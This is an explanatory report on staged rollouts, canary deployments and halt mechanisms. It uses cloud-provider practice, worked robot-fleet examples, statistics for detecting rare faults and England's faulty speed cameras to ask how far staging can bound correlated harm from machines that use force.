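# Staged Rollouts, Canary Deployments and Halt Mechanisms, and Whether They Can Bound the Harm Done by Machines That Use Force

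## What is a staged rollout, and what problem does it solve?

A staged rollout releases new software in steps. Engineers install the new version on a small number of machines, watch them for a while, and go on to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, they stop and usually restore the old version. Companies that run large online services do this routinely because they change their software all the time and a few minutes of trouble can affect millions of people.

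Identical machines tend to fail together when they receive the same change, and staged rollouts address this problem. When one of a company's thousand servers breaks down on its own, the other 999 carry its load and customers notice nothing. But if the company installs a faulty update on all thousand at once, they all break, and the spare servers can't take over because they have the same fault.

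In this report, a *change* is anything that alters how the machines behave: program code, a configuration file, a data file, the weights of an AI model (the numbers it learned in training), or standing orders. A *fleet* is all the units, whether servers, vehicles, robots or weapons, that can receive the same change. *Correlated harm* is harm that many units do at once, or in the same way, because of a shared cause. Reliability engineers call the underlying event, in which many units fail from one cause, a common-mode failure.

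### Why spare machines do not help

The standard defence against breakdowns is redundancy, which means running more machines than the job needs. In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses an example to show how well this works. A machine that is down for one month a year has an availability, the share of the time it works, of about 92%. If a second machine, just as bad, is added and either can carry the full load, the service fails only when both are down. If they break down independently, that happens one twelfth of one twelfth of the time, and availability rises to 99.3%. Brooker gives 99.95% for three machines, though the exact figure rounds to 99.94%. Downtime falls from a month a year with one machine to two and a half days with two and about five hours with three.

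All of this assumes that the machines fail independently. If they go down together, having two, three or three hundred of them still gives 92% availability.

*Exponential Value at Linear Cost* (Brooker, 2023) gives the combined availability of N machines, each with availability A, as 1 − (1 − A)^N. The term (1 − A)^N is the chance that every machine is down at once, and it shrinks very fast as N grows. Brooker then puts all the machines in one data centre with its own availability, D. The formula becomes D × (1 − (1 − A)^N), which cannot exceed D however many machines there are.

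Brooker's D is a building, but a shared software version works the same way. Suppose that once a year a bad update takes down all three machines for a day. Their combined downtime rises from five hours a year to about 29, and 24 of those hours come from the update. The update would cause the same 24 hours of downtime if there were a hundred machines.

AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* gives a more extreme example, in which two servers each have a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, both will fail on the same day about once in 100 million days, but a faulty update could take down both at once.

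### Why updates are such a common cause

Brooker calls software deployment "one of the dominant causes" of machines failing together, and he uses "deployment" to cover configuration changes and the actions of human operators as well as new code. Machines can also fail together because of a power cut, a broken cooling system, a bad batch of parts or a sudden surge of users.

Brooker's reason is that deployments can cross the boundaries that contain other kinds of failure. Engineers guard against power cuts and floods by spreading their machines over separate buildings with separate power supplies and network connections. AWS, for instance, divides its infrastructure into regions, and each region into zones a good distance apart, so that a power cut in one zone doesn't affect the others. But an update can reach every zone at once unless engineers take care to prevent it. AWS therefore avoids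 deploying infrastructure changes to more than one zone at a time.

Even carefully separated servers can fail together. AWS points out that in most such systems every server runs exactly the same software, with the same limits and the same bugs. It compares them to the creatures in the video game *Lemmings*, which all follow the same simple rule, so when one walks off a cliff, the rest follow. Ordinary maintenance can have the same effect. Amazon's engineers used to run commands on the whole fleet in parallel without much concern, to search logs or change an operating system setting. Their tools now work through the servers at a limited speed, so a mistake affects only a small percentage of them.

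Google's experience fits Brooker's argument. *Canarying Releases*, a Google chapter on how the company tests new versions in live use, reports that new software or configuration triggers most of the company's incidents. This is evidence from one company, and Google changes its software far more often than, say, a maker of pacemakers does.

Software has to be updated, because old versions have flaws too and attackers find them. Testing can't catch every bad change before release, since a test environment never quite matches the real world. Some bad changes will therefore get through, and the remaining choice is how many machines they reach. Brooker points out that releasing in steps limits the damage from a bad change but doesn't make a bad change less likely.

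### One update to a thousand robots

Suppose a company runs 1,000 small delivery robots on city pavements and has written a new version of the software that controls when they cross a road. The new version passed every test in the company's yard, but it has a fault that nobody has noticed. In one crossing out of five, the robot stops halfway across the road.

The company installs the new version on 50 robots, 5% of the fleet. These are the *canary*, the first small part of the fleet to receive the change. The other 950 still run the old version and serve as the *control group*, with which the company compares the canary. Both groups need to be on the street at the same time, because if the company compared Tuesday, after the update, with Monday, before it, it could not tell whether a difference came from the update or from rain on Tuesday.

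The robot company also needs to track the 50 updated robots separately from the other 950. These proportions come from a worked example by Google, in which a canary takes 5% of a website's traffic and fails 20% of its requests. The error rate for the whole site is then 1%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary trouble. Likewise, someone who watches only the fleet-wide figure sees about one crossing in a hundred go wrong and may dismiss the problem. Comparing the two groups shows that one crossing in five goes wrong among the updated robots and almost none among the rest.

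The *bake time* is how long the company waits before moving on to the next group. Waiting alone reveals little because, as Brooker notes, software mostly fails when it is doing work. Fifty robots parked in a depot overnight cross no roads, so the company learns nothing about how they handle crossings. How many robots the company needs and how long it must wait are statistical questions, covered in a separate section.

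The *blast radius* is the number of units or people a fault can reach before somebody contains it. Here it is 50 robots and whoever shares a road with them. Without the canary, it would have included all 1,000 robots.

Now the company sees the problem and wants to stop. "Stop" can mean two different things, and much of what follows depends on the distinction.

*Halting the rollout* means that no further robots get the new version. This protects the 950 robots that don't have it, but the 50 that do will keep stopping in the middle of the road.

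*Halting the units* means that the robots themselves stop working. The company might order just the 50 to pull over, or all 1,000 if it does not yet know where the fault lies. This deals with the immediate danger, but parcels go undelivered, and a robot that stops while crossing a road becomes an obstacle.

For a website, the distinction between pausing a bad release and rolling it back rarely matters. Google advises engineers to do both more or less at once, and the worst that happens in between is some more failed page loads. Machines that move among people can injure someone in that time. Once a release has reached the whole fleet, there is no rollout left to halt, and stopping the machines is the only quick option.

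*Rollback* means returning units to the last version known to work. Here, the 50 robots get their old software back and cross roads properly again, but this does not help the cyclist who swerved around one of them that morning and fell. Rollback has a similar limit in software. Brooker warns that it cannot repair data that a faulty version has already corrupted, lost or leaked, and that rollback, one of the best tools for managing risk, often does not work at all for systems that store data.

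The word "canary" comes from coal mining, where miners took caged birds underground because carbon monoxide overcame the birds before people. Smithsonian Magazine credits the idea to the physiologist John Scott Haldane, who investigated an 1896 coal mine explosion. Mental Floss's *The Dark History Behind the Phrase 'Canary in the Coal Mine'* objects that his early reports were about mice and that miners had kept canaries long before him.

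### Machines that use force

This report uses the term *coercive machines* for automated systems whose job is to detain, injure, kill or penalise people on behalf of an authority. Examples include weapons that select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and armed police robots whose software decides when to restrain someone or fire. Speed cameras and other automated penalty systems are milder examples that have been in common use for years. A delivery robot is not a coercive machine, because it hurts people only by accident.

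England recently had a well-documented case of a group of speed cameras going wrong in the same way. On some motorways and main roads, electronic signs change the speed limit with the traffic, and cameras enforce whatever limit the signs display. Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a ministerial statement to Parliament of December 2025, reported that on rare occasions the cameras lagged slightly behind the signs, so they recorded some drivers as speeding under a limit that no longer applied. He said the fault began when the cameras were upgraded. According to The Independent's *Speed camera error sees thousands of drivers fined incorrectly since 2021*, a software update was apparently to blame. The UK government's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) puts the number of affected cameras at 154.

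Over four years, those cameras produced about 2,650 false activations out of some 6 million, a rate under 0.1%. Not every false activation led to a penalty, and a human officer with a speed gun might well do worse. But the low rate also made the fault very hard to see. If the errors were spread evenly, each camera made one about every three months, and anyone who had watched ten upgraded cameras for two weeks would have found one or two false activations among some 3,700. Lightwood did not say whether National Highways, the company that runs these roads, had upgraded a few cameras first. The fault was discovered because a driver challenged a speeding offence.

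By then the upgrade was long finished, so nobody could halt the rollout. On 17 October 2025 National Highways told its supplier to stop passing the cameras' data to the police. This in effect halted the cameras, which stayed in place but could no longer get anyone fined. Police chiefs also ordered forces to drop cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. That meant cancelling tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, although the fault had occurred fewer than 3,000 times. The Home Office later revoked the cameras' official approval, as Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* reported.

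An officer who misreads a sign makes the mistake once, on one road, and the colleague at the next junction probably does not make it. A fault in a shared software version is present in every unit and can appear wherever the same conditions occur. The same is true of software that judges whether a man is holding a phone or a pistol, rather than whether to issue a speeding ticket. If one version gets that wrong in a certain light, every unit running it will make the same mistake in that light, perhaps in twenty cities on the same evening.

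Human forces have a milder form of the same weakness. A bad order or training course also reaches thousands of officers, but some of them will hesitate, ask questions or quietly ignore it. Identical copies of a program do not vary in this way.

One advantage of uniformity is that errors are easier to correct afterwards. Because the cameras all had the same fault and kept records, National Highways could search four years of data and give the police what they needed to start contacting the people affected. Lightwood promised refunds to anyone wrongly fined and the removal of wrongly imposed penalty points. This would be much harder to do for the scattered errors of individual officers. But it works only for penalties that an authority can reverse, which excludes injuries such as gunshot wounds.

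Staged rollout is an appealing way to release machines that use force, because only a few are released at a time while someone watches, ready to stop them. Whether it is good enough depends partly on how much harm staging prevents and which faults it misses, and the evidence on that comes mostly from ordinary software. It also depends on whether the method still works when the first units to receive a bad change are armed. Such units may quickly build up what Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, calls "damage potential", the damage a system can do before a human corrects it, possibly within seconds. Finally, someone must have the authority to order a stop and be sure that others will obey.

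## How does releasing in stages limit the harm a bad change does?

A change at Amazon Web Services usually takes four or five working days to reach every region where the company has servers, and much of that time is deliberate waiting. AWS (2021) described the procedure in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, and attached an article by AWS engineer Clare Liguori that covers every step.

### One release from start to finish

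A release begins with a code review, in which a colleague of the engineer who wrote the change reads and approves it. After that, no person has to approve anything. An automated system called the pipeline builds the program and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of code against simulated surroundings. It then installs the change in a series of test environments. The last, known as gamma, copies the live service as closely as possible, including its alarms.

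In gamma, the pipeline first updates a single machine and runs it alongside the old ones for half an hour or an hour. Old and new versions have to work together during a release, and this test lets AWS find incompatibilities in advance, such as the new version writing data in a format that the old one can't read.

The pipeline then updates the live service in waves. When Liguori wrote, AWS had 24 regions containing 76 zones, and updating them one by one would be safest but could take weeks. In her example, the first wave is a single region with little traffic. The second is a single region with a lot of traffic, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. The third is three regions, the fourth is up to 12, and the fifth is the rest. Even in the late waves, the pipeline updates only one zone (or a smaller division of the service) per region at a time.

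In each wave, the pipeline first updates one machine, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone, and then replaces the others in batches of no more than a third. If traffic were even across all 76 zones, a tenth of one zone's traffic would be about 0.13% of the total. The true share is probably smaller, since AWS starts in a quiet region.

A typical pipeline waits at least one hour after each single-machine stage, at least 12 hours after the first wave, and at least two to four hours after each later one. Because hours with little traffic give little evidence that a change is safe, it can also require a minimum amount of work, such as 100 requests to a particular function. If an alarm goes off at any point, the pipeline automatically restores the old version. It doesn't start releases at night, at weekends or on holidays, when engineers take longer to respond,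 and many teams also avoid Fridays.

*Advancing safe deployment practices* (del Amo Casado, 2020) describes a similar route for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. A change goes first to canary regions, which are complete Azure regions used by Microsoft's own services and a few invited outside customers. It then enters a pilot phase, which is still fairly small but includes more varied hardware, since some faults appear only on certain processors. After that the change spreads region by region. Central policy, rather than individual developers, sets the bake times. These waits are meant to expose the change to a whole day's range of use, because office workers come online in the morning and gamers in the evening.

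Google's *Testing for Reliability* offers a simpler rule of thumb. The new version gets 0.1% of user traffic on the first day, 1% on the second, 10% on the third and all of it on the fourth, while engineers vary the location of the servers they update. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* gives the example of a release that goes to a few machines in one data centre, then to the whole data centre, then to every machine worldwide.

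Published practices differ on whether to wait longer early or late in a release. AWS waits longest near the beginning, when it has least reason to trust the change. Microsoft does much the same with its online services, where a version that has already run at scale moves through the later groups more quickly. But Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices*, its guidance for Azure customers, advises longer bake times for each successive group, to cover more time zones and usage patterns. AWS's approach is better for catching rare faults, because a small group of machines takes much longer than a large one to run into them.

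### Who goes first

Some users have to receive a change first, and companies choose these canary users in different ways. Starting where there is little traffic exposes the fewest people but also produces the least evidence, so AWS releases to a busy region right after a quiet one.

A company can also release a change to its own staff first. Microsoft sends changes to its online services first to the team that wrote them, then to all its employees, and then to an initial group of customers about ten times larger. Facebook's first canary, according to *Canary Release*, is visible only to employees and has every new feature switched on. Employees know whom to complain to, but they are not typical users, and a fault that affects only hospitals or schools may not affect anyone at Microsoft.

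After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, changed how it updates the system that runs customers' own programs. Cloudflare explained in 2026 that this system now consists of several independent copies, one of which handles only traffic for customers on the free plan. New versions go to these customers first. The least critical groups get updates sooner and more often, and the most critical get them more slowly. Cloudflare started this process more than 50 times in one seven-day period, and successive releases often overlapped. It expects that a change that broke traffic would now affect only a small percentage of free customers before automatic checks caught it, though it made this prediction soon after finishing the work.

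Unlike the outsiders in Azure's canary regions, the free customers did not volunteer, but they pay nothing and get improvements early as well as faults. This seems fair enough when the worst outcome is a website that is offline for a few minutes. It would be much harder to defend if the first group risked injury, because ranking people from least to most critical would then mean ranking how much their injuries matter.

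### How much harm a canary prevents

Google's example of a version that fails 20% of requests also gives a very simple model of how much harm a canary prevents. Sending that version 5% of the traffic instead of all of it lowers the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%, a 20-fold reduction in harm.

The model assumes an even load and counts only failed requests, so it leaves out harms such as a leak of private data. It also assumes that engineers need about as long to detect and reverse a fault with a canary as without one. That is reasonable for a busy website, where even 5% of the traffic produces plenty of errors within seconds. But when harm is rare, a small canary takes far longer to reveal it, so the calculation has to change.

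An operator has a fleet of N units and installs the new version on a fraction f of them. Each unit has λ encounters an hour in which something could go wrong, and in each encounter the fault in the new version does harm with probability p, independently of the others. On average, the updated units cause f·N·λ·p harms per hour.

One accident proves little, since the old version has accidents too. Suppose the company raises the alarm after k harms, a number that depends on how common accidents are anyway and how many false alarms the company will put up with. When the alarm goes off, exactly k harms have happened. The updated units then carry on doing harm at the same average rate until they stop, and the time this takes is the halt latency, τ. The expected total is:

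H = k + f·N·λ·p·τ

The average wait for the alarm is k divided by the hourly rate, f·N·λ·p.

Suppose a company has 10,000 delivery robots. Each has two risky encounters an hour, and the new version does harm in one in a thousand of these encounters. The company raises the alarm at the third harm and then needs half an hour to stop the updated robots.

| | Whole fleet at once | 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
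| Robots updated | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harms per hour | 20 | 0.2 |
| Average wait for the third harm | 9 minutes | 15 hours |
| Harms before the alarm | 3 | 3 |
| Harms between alarm and stop | 10 | 0.1 |
| Expected total | 13 | 3.1 |

The canary prevents about ten of 13 harms. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the hundredfold reduction Google's model would predict for a 1% canary.

Both columns include three harms before the alarm because the alarm relies on them as evidence of the fault. A canary slows these harms and leaves the company fewer robots to stop afterwards, but it can't reveal the fault without them. Shrinking the canary from 100 robots to ten reduces the expected total only from 3.1 to 3.01, and it lengthens the average wait for the alarm from 15 hours to more than six days. Getting well below three requires raising the alarm sooner, either by accepting more false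 alarms or by counting something less serious than harm, such as emergency braking. Three failed page loads are tolerable, but if the harms are broken legs, even a perfectly executed canary release with this alarm puts three people in hospital.

For a busy website, the k harms needed to trigger the alarm barely matter, and Google's result nearly holds. Suppose a site gets 1,000 requests a second and a new version fails a fifth of them. The alarm needs 100 failures, and stopping the release then takes ten minutes. A full release fails about 120,100 requests and a 5% canary about 6,100, which is close to the factor of 20.

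The 15-hour wait is longer than the 12 hours that a typical AWS pipeline allows after its first wave, so the release may well have moved on to the next wave before the third harm happens. In that case the relevant f is the fraction updated when the alarm goes off. Google's rule of thumb still works quite well here. On the first day ten robots would do about half a harm on average, and on the second day 100 robots would do about five. The alarm goes off before the end of the second day about nine times out of ten. If it doesn't, 1,000 robots have the new version on the third day, the alarm follows within an hour or two, and the expected total is about four harms. The overall average is around 3.2 harms, nearly as good as keeping the release at 100 robots until the alarm goes off.

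The formula understates the harm of a full release, partly because it uses the same halt latency in both columns, though ten thousand units may take much longer to fix than a hundred. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* warns that if a company releases a defect to all its systems at once, correcting it for every customer can take several days.

It also assumes that twice as many updated units do twice as much harm. Google finds that most software faults behave this way and calls them faults of order one. In a fault of order two, one user's request damages data that another user's request reads later, so the harm grows with the square of the traffic. A canary with 1% of the traffic would then cause harm at only a ten-thousandth of the rate of a full release, so a canary that showed no problems would be poor evidence that the change is safe.

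Engineers can estimate a fault's order from the first reports if the release is growing exponentially. Let C be the number of reports so far, R the current number per hour, and K the time traffic takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. The order is then R × K / C. When traffic grows tenfold a day, K is about 10 hours and 25 minutes. After twelve reports, the order is probably one if new reports are arriving at 1.15 an hour, and two if they are arriving at 2.3 an hour. The estimate is rough with so few reports, but Google considers it important to catch higher-order faults during the release because the trouble they cause can grow very quickly.

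### When every updated unit fails at once

Now suppose the new version contains a damaged file that crashes the robots' software as soon as it is loaded. Here the harms are not independent. Every updated robot fails at the same moment, so the number of failures is f × N. A full release stops 10,000 robots in the street, and a 1% canary stops 100.

The canary prevents 9,900 failures here, compared with about ten in the earlier example. All the harm is done before anyone can react, so the total depends only on how many units had the new version, not on the alarm threshold or the halt latency. The company also doesn't have to wait 15 hours for evidence, because 100 crashed robots are obvious at once. Spare machines cannot protect against this sort of correlated failure, and staging does the most good for the least delay in these cases.

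A smaller first stage also helps much more against a synchronised fault than against a rare one. With ten robots in the canary instead of 100, a synchronised fault makes only ten fail, but a fault that does harm once in a thousand encounters would take days to appear. This is a good reason to begin with a tiny stage to catch synchronised faults, then grow quickly to find rare ones in a reasonable time. AWS and Google both release this way.

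The protection from releasing in stages depends on the crash happening during the bake time. In October 2025 a bad configuration got through every release stage at Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for directing internet traffic to customers' websites, because the crash came after the health checks had passed.

### What the waiting costs

Staging can make a fault harder to find if the checks miss it. Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025) argues that this happens with releases that raise the new version's share of traffic in small steps, such as 1%, 5% and 10%. An engineer who knows that something is wrong, but not what, usually looks at a graph for when the trouble began. The error rate jumps after an all-at-once release but creeps up during a gradual one, so the graph doesn't show that the release was the cause, particularly if several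 changes were spreading at the same time. The post favors releasing region by region, because companies usually already have separate graphs for each region.

In the robot example, each extra hour spent looking for the fault while the whole fleet runs the update causes 20 harms, twice as many as the canary prevented. If every missed fault took one hour longer to diagnose, a gradual release would do more harm than good once it missed about a third of such faults. This calculation is rough and its numbers are invented, and the post has no data on how often missed faults take longer to diagnose. The company could also halt all the robots while it looks for the fault.

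How long to wait depends on the kind of change. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, report that new software takes two to three weeks to spread through the service, and that daily updates to its security data, such as lists of malicious addresses, bake for over 12 hours. Customers' own settings used to spread worldwide in five to ten minutes, because customers expect a setting to take effect when they change it. Both of Front Door's outages in October 2025 came from this fastest category.

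Microsoft then slowed the release of new settings to about 45 minutes. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft had cut this to about 20 minutes by March 2026 and was aiming for 15 by the end of April. Microsoft regained some of the speed by adding to every server a process, called the Food Taster, that loads each new configuration before the processes that serve customers do. If a configuration crashes the Food Taster, no customer notices.

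Delay does the most harm when the change is an urgent repair. Brooker points out that attackers may learn of a security flaw at the same time as the engineers who have to fix it.

Suppose that all 10,000 robots have the fault that causes 20 harms an hour, and that the company has just written a fix. Google's four-day schedule would leave most of the fleet unrepaired for three days, during which the old version would cause about 1,390 more harms. Releasing the fix to every robot immediately would avoid those harms, but if the fix caused a crash of the kind described above, all 10,000 robots would fail together.

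The company could also try the fix on 100 robots for one hour and then release it to the rest. The delay would allow about 20 harms, but a fault that crashes the robots would affect only 100 of them instead of 10,000. If a crashed robot counts as one harm, the delay is worth it whenever the chance of such a fault is more than about one in 500. A hurried fix may well be riskier than that. Alternatively, the company could halt every robot until the fix has been through all its stages, which would prevent the accidents but also stop deliveries.

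AWS puts urgent changes through the same steps as any other change, but with shorter waits. Very experienced engineers examine the change first, the team keeps other changes out of the pipeline, and people watch the release as it happens. Azure can release a change everywhere at once to deal with an extremely critical vulnerability, which del Amo Casado describes as a very rare exception. Based on the robot figures, releasing everywhere at once would be a mistake unless attackers could take over the whole fleet within the hour. Microsoft advises its customers to decide in advance who may approve such a shortcut and on what grounds, and to run any skipped tests alongside the release.

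## How large must a canary be, and how long must it run, to catch a fault?

The size and duration a canary needs depend mostly on how rare the fault is. If a fault spoils one in five road crossings, a canary finds it within minutes. But a company may replace its software before a canary finds a fault that injures someone once in a million encounters.

### Comparing the canary with the control group

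The old version has accidents too, so an accident in the canary doesn't prove that the new version is at fault. Engineers need to know whether the canary does worse than a control group running the old version at the same time. Suppose the delivery robots have twice as many accidents in the rain. If the company updates all of them on a dry evening and it rains the next day, a harmless update will look dangerous. If it rains before the update and is dry afterwards, an update that doubles the accident rate will look harmless.

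Google warns against such before-and-after comparisons because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. These comparisons put the new version on every machine, so a large fault shows up sooner but affects every user. The measurements must also be limited to the time when the canary was running. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and engineers judge it by the errors of the past hour, they may blame it for errors that happened before it started.

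### How Google's service reaches a verdict

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated this comparison for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A separate rollout tool installs the change on some machines and sends the service the lists of canary and control machines and the period to compare. The service fetches measurements for both groups, such as the crash rate and the share of failed requests, and runs a statistical check on each. Every check ends in PASS or FAIL, and a single FAIL fails the whole evaluation. If the service can't reach a verdict, it returns NONE. The rollout tool then continues the rollout, rolls it back or alerts a person.

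The service needs at least five minutes of data. In that time, 100 robots with two risky encounters an hour each would have about 17 encounters in total. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 98% if the fault causes a failure in one encounter in five, but less than 2% if it causes a failure in one in a thousand.

Some measurements are naturally erratic, so the service keeps a history of each check's results in similar releases and ignores failures that are typical of them. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if engineers keep retrying a release with a real fault, the service eventually treats the fault as normal and stops flagging it. Engineers have also ignored a FAIL result and released a broken version.

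Another weakness matters more for machines that can hurt people, because the number of wrongful injuries should be zero nearly all the time. The service makes only relative comparisons, such as whether errors rose by more than 5%. These work very badly when the usual value is zero, according to the known issues listed in the Communications of the ACM version of the article.

Google's team believes the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and reports that groups that don't use it have noticeably more such outages. But the team found the benefit very hard to measure, and groups that adopt such a tool may be more careful anyway.

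### How many encounters it takes

If a fault does harm with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n encounters without any harm is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)^n must fall to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n must be about 3/p.

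A canary of 100 robots has 200 encounters an hour. For a 95% chance of at least one harm, it needs 3,000 encounters if p is 0.001, which take 15 hours. If p is one in a million, it needs three million, which take 15,000 hours, or 1.7 years. The table gives the time needed for that chance, and the harm a fleet of 10,000 robots would do in a year if nobody found the fault.

| Chance of harm per encounter | 100 robots | 1,000 robots | 10,000 robots | Harms a year, whole fleet |
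|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes | 175,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 days | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 17,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.7 years | 2 months | 6 days | 175 |

In the bottom row, a canary of 100 robots would still have a better than even chance of having missed the fault after four months. That fault would injure 175 people a year once every robot had it.

These times are for seeing a single harm. If the company waits for a third harm before raising the alarm, as in the earlier staging example, it has only a 58% chance of catching the one-in-a-thousand fault in 15 hours. It would need about 31 hours for a 95% chance.

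By the same arithmetic, if n encounters have passed without harm, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, the researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver trouble, they could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases, so they added a control group of similar size.

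By this rule, a short canary can exclude only high rates of harm. Google says that a team releasing 20 times a day needs much shorter canaries than one releasing weekly, and strongly advises running only one at a time, so the team releasing 20 times a day can run each for at most 72 minutes. In that time 100 robots have 240 encounters, and if all of them go well, the company can exclude only harm rates above one in 80 encounters.

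It also assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm. When a drug trial has found no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. England's faulty speed cameras produced about one false activation in 2,300. To have a 95% chance of finding one, investigators would have had to check roughly 6,800 activations against what the signs showed at the time. Counting fines alone would not have revealed the fault.

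If the old version also does harm, a single accident is not enough to show that the new one is worse. Suppose the old version does harm once in a thousand encounters and the new one twice. A canary of 100 robots has 10,000 encounters in 50 hours, in which the old version would do harm about 10 times and the new one about 20. If the company raises the alarm at 16 harms, it will wrongly flag a version as safe as the old one just under 5% of the time and catch the doubled rate 84% of the time. This assumes that the company knows the old version's rate precisely, which is reasonable with 9,900 robots still running it.

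Companies can shorten the wait by counting something more common than injuries. If a fault causes 100 emergency stops for every injury, a canary of 100 robots would reveal the one-in-a-million fault in about six days instead of 1.7 years. But this only works for faults that cause emergency stops, and a robot that fails to see a pedestrian doesn't brake. No sample size will reveal a fault if the conditions that trigger it never occur during the canary.

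### False alarms and repeated looks

A single statistical test of one measurement, set at the usual 5% level, gives a false alarm one time in 20 when the two versions are equally good. If engineers run 12 independent checks and stop the release when any of them fails, the chance of a false alarm rises to 46%. Google recommends choosing perhaps no more than a dozen measurements and leaving out those, such as processor use, that can rise without hurting users. Engineers who get too many false alarms tend to ignore the canary or switch it off.

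Repeatedly testing the same measurement also produces more false alarms. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers at Netflix kept rerunning tests designed for a single use in the hope of catching faults early. They simulated 100 canaries in which the new version was identical to the old one, and ran two standard tests, each set at the 5% level, after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. The tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations.

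A sequential test avoids this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% however often anyone looks. The Netflix version estimates how the measurements are distributed in each group, draws a margin of error around each estimate, and stops when there is a point where the two margins don't overlap. It gave no false alarms in the same 100 simulations. However, with 1,000 observations in a group, its margin is about twice as wide as in a single-use test, and narrowing it to the same width takes about four times as much data.

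On a busy service, a sequential test can still find faults quickly. In one Netflix canary, videos took longer to start, and the sequential test detected it after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos at all, and the test found it in 11 seconds. The single-use tests would have taken 30 minutes or more, according to Lindon and colleagues. They also note that the test takes longer for a device that few people use, because little data comes in. Every statistical method needs encounters to supply its data. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) adapts the approach to counts of errors. This version suits injuries better than one designed for measurements such as waiting times.

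A test that allows unlimited looks is wasteful when the experiment has a fixed end date. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) checked the results of experiments at Meta daily, starting on the fifth day. Each time, they calculated how likely the final result was to favour the change, then launched it early if the chance was high or abandoned it if the chance was low. On about 2,000 online experiments, the method cut the average length from 14 days to about eight.

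Their guarantees depend on people obeying the rule at once. If a team should abandon a change under the rule but keeps collecting data, a useless change gets more chances to look good. Perini and colleagues therefore recommend that software enforce the decision. Researchers running medical trials are also tempted to continue past their stopping rules.

They also corrected for a problem that affects canaries generally. The same users return every day, so each day adds less new information than the last. By their formula, if the results of any two days had a correlation of 0.2, 14 days of data would give about as much information as four independent days. The same problem arises when a hundred robots cross the same streets every day, so the company may learn much less from 3,000 encounters than the rule of three implies.

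A version that passes the test can still be harmful. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes judging changes with no clear effect by their expected loss, which is the probability that the change is harmful multiplied by the harm it would then cause. A release whose expected loss exceeds a preset limit is blocked, whatever the test result. If two versions each have a 10% chance of being worse, but one would cause 20 extra harms an hour and the other 0.2, their expected losses are 2 and 0.02 extra harms an hour.

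### Setting a budget for harm

So far the size of each stage has been a matter of custom. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, calculate it from a limit on the total harm of the release. Their method works like this:

1. The operator chooses a harm budget, B, and a tolerance, δ, which is the acceptable chance of using up the budget. Harm counts as negative, so a budget of ten harms is B = −10.
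2. R_T is the total effect of the new version on all the units that received it, over all T stages. For each unit, the effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the old version. The release must satisfy P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ.
3. The operator divides δ among the stages. If stage t gets a tolerance Δ_t, the product of all the terms (1 − Δ_t) must be at least 1 − δ. With δ = 5% and five equal stages, each gets 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.02%.
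4. After each stage, the method uses the results so far to estimate how much of the budget is gone, how harmful the new version is and how uncertain both estimates are.
5. It then picks the largest next stage for which the chance of exhausting the budget stays within that stage's tolerance, up to half of the units. If even one unit would be too many, no unit gets the new version.

Nobody can observe what the old version would have done for an updated unit, so the method estimates it from the control group.

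Suppose the robot company has a budget of ten harms, and the first 100 robots did three in 15 hours, so seven more would exhaust it. For simplicity, assume that the old version does no harm and that the new one is known to do harm once per thousand encounters on average. A robot working round the clock has 48 encounters a day, so 146 robots would average seven harms a day and have about an even chance of exhausting the budget in one day. To keep that chance to 1.02%, the company could run the new version on only about 48 robots the next day, which means taking the update off more than half of its canary. The real method would allow even fewer, because it also accounts for uncertainty about the harm rate.

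In this example, 48 robots keep running a version that has already caused three harms. The method controls whether the budget runs out, so a company that wants to stop as soon as the new version looks worse needs a separate rule.

Li and colleagues tested the method in 5,000 simulated releases of ten stages with 500 units each, a budget of −500 and a 5% tolerance for the risk of exhausting it. With four kinds of outcome, including yes-or-no results and results with occasional extreme values, about 1.2% of releases exhausted the budget. In a fifth test, the new version got steadily worse from stage to stage, and the method failed to keep the risk within 5%. It predicts each stage from earlier ones, so it always underestimates a fault that is growing.

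They also simulated a version that starts out harmful and improves as engineers repair it. Holding back part of the budget in the early stages made the overall release faster, because more of the budget was left once the version had become good.

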